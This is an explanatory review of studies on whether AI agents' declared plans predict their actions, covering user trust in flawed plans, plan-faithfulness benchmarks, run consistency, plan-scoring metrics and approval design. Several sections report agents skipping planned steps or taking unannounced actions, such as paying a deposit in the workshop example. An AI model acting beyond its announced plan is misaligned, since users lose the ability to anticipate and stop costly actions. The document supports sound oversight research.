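In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation, including exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the actions, some could do both and some neither. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed.

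Judging by the published averages, about 87% of the 127 participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted them, whether the plans were correct or flawed. The currency plan put two transactions in one step, so the agent always missed one of them. Between 80% and 89% of these participants trusted that plan, even though the tutorial had explained the rule of one action per step.

Not all of that trust was misplaced. He and colleagues asked people whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, and counted trust in any flawed plan as a mistake. But when people couldn't edit the flawed credit card plan, the agent still got the right result 72% to 78% of the time. The trip plan was correct, but without help the agent succeeded only 6% of the time, mostly because it chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, a mistake nobody could have seen in the plan.

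Across all the tasks, the agent got the wrong result in about a third of the cases where it had a top-quality plan. Nearly half of these failures came from wrong details, such as a wrong value for an action. In nearly all the rest, the agent failed to produce a valid action.

When people edited the plans, the average quality of the currency plan rose from 2.0 to about 2.3 out of 5, but the scores of the correct plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old in 2025, so its error rates are weak evidence of how often current agents make mistakes. People may still struggle to tell good plans from bad ones with newer agents, especially if bad plans become rarer and harder to spot.

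Asking people questions about a plan may reduce their overreliance on it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, others had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to the mental effort, but participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

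### Plans that people and agents write together

Some systems let the user and the agent write the plan together. In *Cocoa* (2024), 16 researchers used an agent inside a document editor to work on questions from their own projects. They could rewrite steps, take over steps from the agent and change the plan after seeing results. They edited 28 of 86 steps. They found the system easier to steer than the same agent in a chat window, and not significantly harder to use.

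The study didn't test whether the plans helped people predict what the agent would do. In open-ended research, a first plan may be a poor forecast anyway, because the user's aims change. Several participants worked out what they wanted to explore only after seeing the results of the early steps.

In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices, all at the same time. Four said it followed its plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it didn't take up their changes. One participant noticed that the agent was looking for ticket prices on an unofficial website but decided to trust the result.

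### Whether the agent keeps to its plan

Experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithful such plans are. A language model wrote a plan, which then went to an ordinary agent that chose one action at a time. A run passed if the agent carried out every checkable step in the announced order, even if it took other actions in between. The table gives the share of runs that passed, with ranges across three models.

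| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The test is strict because a single skipped step fails the whole run. An agent with an independent 90% chance of carrying out each step would complete 66% of four-step plans and 43% of eight-step plans. Some drop is therefore expected as plans get longer, but the drop for household chores is far steeper than in this example.

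People also disagree about what counts as carrying out a step. Two people who checked 100 of the household runs had an agreement score of only 0.35, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The automatic checker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, so the percentages are rough.

A designer can enforce a plan by having ordinary code give the agent one step at a time. Following a fixed plan this way raised one model's success rate on household chores from 48% to 56%. Two methods that are harder to anticipate raised the same model, DeepSeek-V4, further. Splitting the task into subgoals and delegating them raised its success rate to 84%, and trying several plans and keeping the best result raised it to 92%, partly because this method had more than one attempt at each task.

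In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four different models. The standard instructions set out four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and check the fix. One model usually skipped writing the test, while another followed the phases in order but added work that wasn't in the plan. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced these departures and helped the agents fix more bugs.

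When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, the agents fell back on ways of working they had learned in training. Someone who has used a particular model for months may therefore foresee some departures from the plan that a newcomer who knows only the plan would miss.

### Watching the first actions

An agent's first actions can reveal which of several approaches it has taken. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 small office tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. When two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time. This was partly because the runs were short, with even the hard tasks averaging only about three tool calls.

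How much a user can learn from an agent's first actions depends on the model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares ten runs of each of 100 tasks for four models. By the second step, runs with Llama had diverged in about half of the tasks, and runs with Claude and GPT-5 in only 4% to 6%. The first search query largely determined what followed, so a user watching the Llama agent can learn a lot about the rest of the run from that query. The first steps of the Claude and GPT-5 agents are easier to predict, but a user learns less from them about the rest of the run because they are nearly the same every time.

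Longer runs varied more with all four models, so predictions based on the first steps probably become less accurate as the task goes on. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) trained a measure that estimates, at each turn, how much separate runs are likely to diverge from then on. A designer could use a similar measure to warn users when an agent's next actions are especially hard to predict.

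Waiting to see how an agent behaves is risky if its first actions can do damage. A user who sees an agent email the wrong customer may be better able to predict the next email, but it is too late to stop the first one.

### Comparing repeated runs

Yagubyan scores the similarity of two runs by comparing the order of their tool calls:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer run}}$$

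If one run searches the inbox, looks up a contact and creates a calendar event, and another skips the lookup, the edit distance is 1 and the similarity is 0.67. Runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.87. The details the agents gave the tools, such as dates and search terms, matched less well, with an average overlap of 0.69.

Yagubyan calls the variation in details benign because it didn't predict failure. But the variation still matters to someone trying to anticipate the agent. For example, a user may know that the agent will send an email without knowing what the email will contain.

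Vague requests made the agents less consistent. For requests like "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the overlap in details was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearer ones. Only four of the tasks were vague, but the result suggests that users can make an agent easier to anticipate by saying exactly what they want.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. They measured the two on different scales, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to solve a task. More capable agents may therefore be harder to anticipate.

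An agent's consistency also limits how well anyone can predict its actions from past runs alone. Suppose an agent takes one path in 60% of runs, a second in 30% and a third in 10%. The best strategy is to guess the first path every time, which is right 60% of the time. Two runs picked at random match 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). In general, the best possible success rate lies between this matching rate and its square root, here 46% and 68%. A user can do better only with evidence about the current run, such as its plan or first actions.

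*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) describes clinical agents whose actions changed between runs of the same case, and warns that a benchmark score can stay the same despite such changes. However, no agent in the study changed what it ordered on a task it passed every time.

Repeated runs also have practical limits. A designer can't let an agent send a real email ten times to see whether the wording changes, and a simulation leaves out some of what the agent will encounter in use.

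### Scoring a plan against what happened

To measure how good a forecast a plan was, a designer can compare its steps with the agent's actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to organise a workshop:

| Step | In the plan | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Yes | Yes |
| Check the team's calendars | Yes | Yes |
| Ask the user to confirm the date | Yes | No |
| Search for venues | Yes | Yes |
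| Compare prices | Yes | Yes |
| Create an account on a booking site | No | Yes |
| Book a venue | Yes | Yes |
| Pay a deposit | No | Yes |
| Add the workshop to the calendar | Yes | No |
| Email the team | Yes | Yes |
| Email a caterer | No | Yes |

The agent announced 8 steps and carried out 9, and 6 steps are on both lists:

$$\text{announced steps that occurred} = \frac{6}{8} = 75\% \qquad \text{actions foretold} = \frac{6}{9} \approx 67\%$$

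The designer needs both figures because an unhelpful plan can score 100% on either one. A plan with the single step "Read the request" would do so on the first while leaving eight of the nine actions unannounced, and a plan that listed every action the agent could take would do so on the second.

Liu and colleagues use three similar scores. The first is the share of planned phases that occurred, which is also 75% here. The second is the share of planned phases that occurred in the right order. The third is the number of planned phases divided by the total number of planned and unplanned phases, which is 8 ÷ 11, or 73%, here. Their overall score is the cube root of the product of the three. Skipping a phase counts heavily because it lowers both of the first two scores. An unplanned kind of action counts once, however often the agent repeats it.

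In Liu and colleagues' study, two people and the researchers' program agreed almost perfectly (0.99) when sorting actions into broad phases, compared with 0.35 for the detailed steps in the household tasks. Broad phases are easier to score, but users learn less from them, since "fix the code" doesn't specify which files the agent will change.

When an agent changes its plan partway through a run, *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) judges each stretch of the run against the plan in force at the time. This is fair to an agent that revises its plan for a good reason, but an agent that rewrote its plan just before every action would get a perfect score and still surprise the user every time. The designer should therefore also score the run against the last plan the user saw.

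None of these scores reflects how much a surprise matters. Creating an account and paying a deposit each count as one unannounced action, though most users would care far more about the deposit. A designer should separately list unannounced actions that are costly or hard to undo.

A high score also doesn't show that people can predict the agent, since users may not read the plan or may misunderstand it. None of these studies asked people to guess a language-model agent's next actions. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) comes closest, but its agents followed fixed scripts. Participants saw three examples of an agent's behaviour in a grid world and the start of a fourth, then predicted its next five steps. A similar test could pause a language-model agent after its plan or its second action and ask users which tool it will use next and with what inputs.

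### Designing for fewer surprises

Five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI found its plans wordy or complained that single steps combined several ideas. But many failures in the study by He and colleagues came from details such as the choice of itinerary. A reasonable compromise is to keep the plan short, with one action per step, and show important details once the agent has filled them in. Plans for open-ended work can be even shorter. Some researchers who used Cocoa for brainstorming preferred to plan one step at a time.

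Approving a plan doesn't settle those details, so users also need a chance to approve some individual actions. In Magentic-UI, the developer labels each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires the user's approval, for example, and scrolling a page never does. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether approval is required. Half the participants saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted to approve payments.

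Approval helps only if the user spots the problem. When participants in the study by He and colleagues could correct the trip-planning agent as it worked, but not edit its plan, its success rate rose from 6% to only 23%. Interviews with 12 people, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), also suggest that users can describe lapses in their oversight of agents but may not recognise them as they happen.

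Users also need to know when the agent departs from its plan. Magentic-UI asks for approval whenever it makes a new plan. Three participants wanted to see more clearly what had changed, and three found it excessive to have to approve a change they had just requested. Mozannar and colleagues could address both complaints by highlighting the changed steps and asking for approval only when the agent initiated the change.

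The agent should report skipped steps as well as new ones. In the workshop example, the user expected to confirm the date before the agent booked anything. A program that compared each action with the plan could have told the user that nobody had confirmed the date and stopped the agent before it booked the venue.
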